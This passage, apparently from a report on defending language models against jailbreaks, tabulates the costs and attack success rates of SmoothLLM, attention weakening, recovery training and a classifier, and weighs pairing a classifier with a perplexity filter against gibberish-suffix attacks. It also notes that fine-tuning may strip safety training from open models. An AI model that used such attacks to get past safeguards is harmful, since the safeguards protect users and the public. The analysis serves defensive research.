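| SmoothLLM | Fragility of the input | Several responses per prompt | Up to 14 points fewer instructions followed | Harmful responses still 23 to 31%, with attacks run against the defended model |
| Weakened attention links | Influence of the user's text on the template | Small | Loss of up to 2.2 points | 9 to 24% success for ready-made suffixes; none fitted to the defence |
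| Recovery training | Response after a harmful opening | None after training | Loss of 2.3 points in win rate | About 18% success for gibberish suffixes |
| Probe and exchange classifier | Meaning of the whole exchange | 3.5% of the older classifiers' cost | At most 0.05% of traffic refused | One high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts by people trying to defeat it |

None of these studies reports results for junk sequences. The classifier has the strongest evidence of working against people trying to defeat it. Its method also applies most directly to junking, because the harmful response is readable even though the input is not. The main alternative is the perplexity filter, which acts earlier and on any subject but causes more false alarms.

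The two defences could work well together because they use different evidence. If each missed 10 per cent of junking attempts and their errors were independent, only 1 per cent would get past both. The errors might not stay independent against an attacker who knew about both defences, but that attacker would need an input that was likely as text and a response that did not appear harmful.

A company can use any of these defences on its own service. When people run an open model themselves, only retraining still protects it, because its effects are in the weights they download. Qi and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment suggests that even this protection may be easy to remove.
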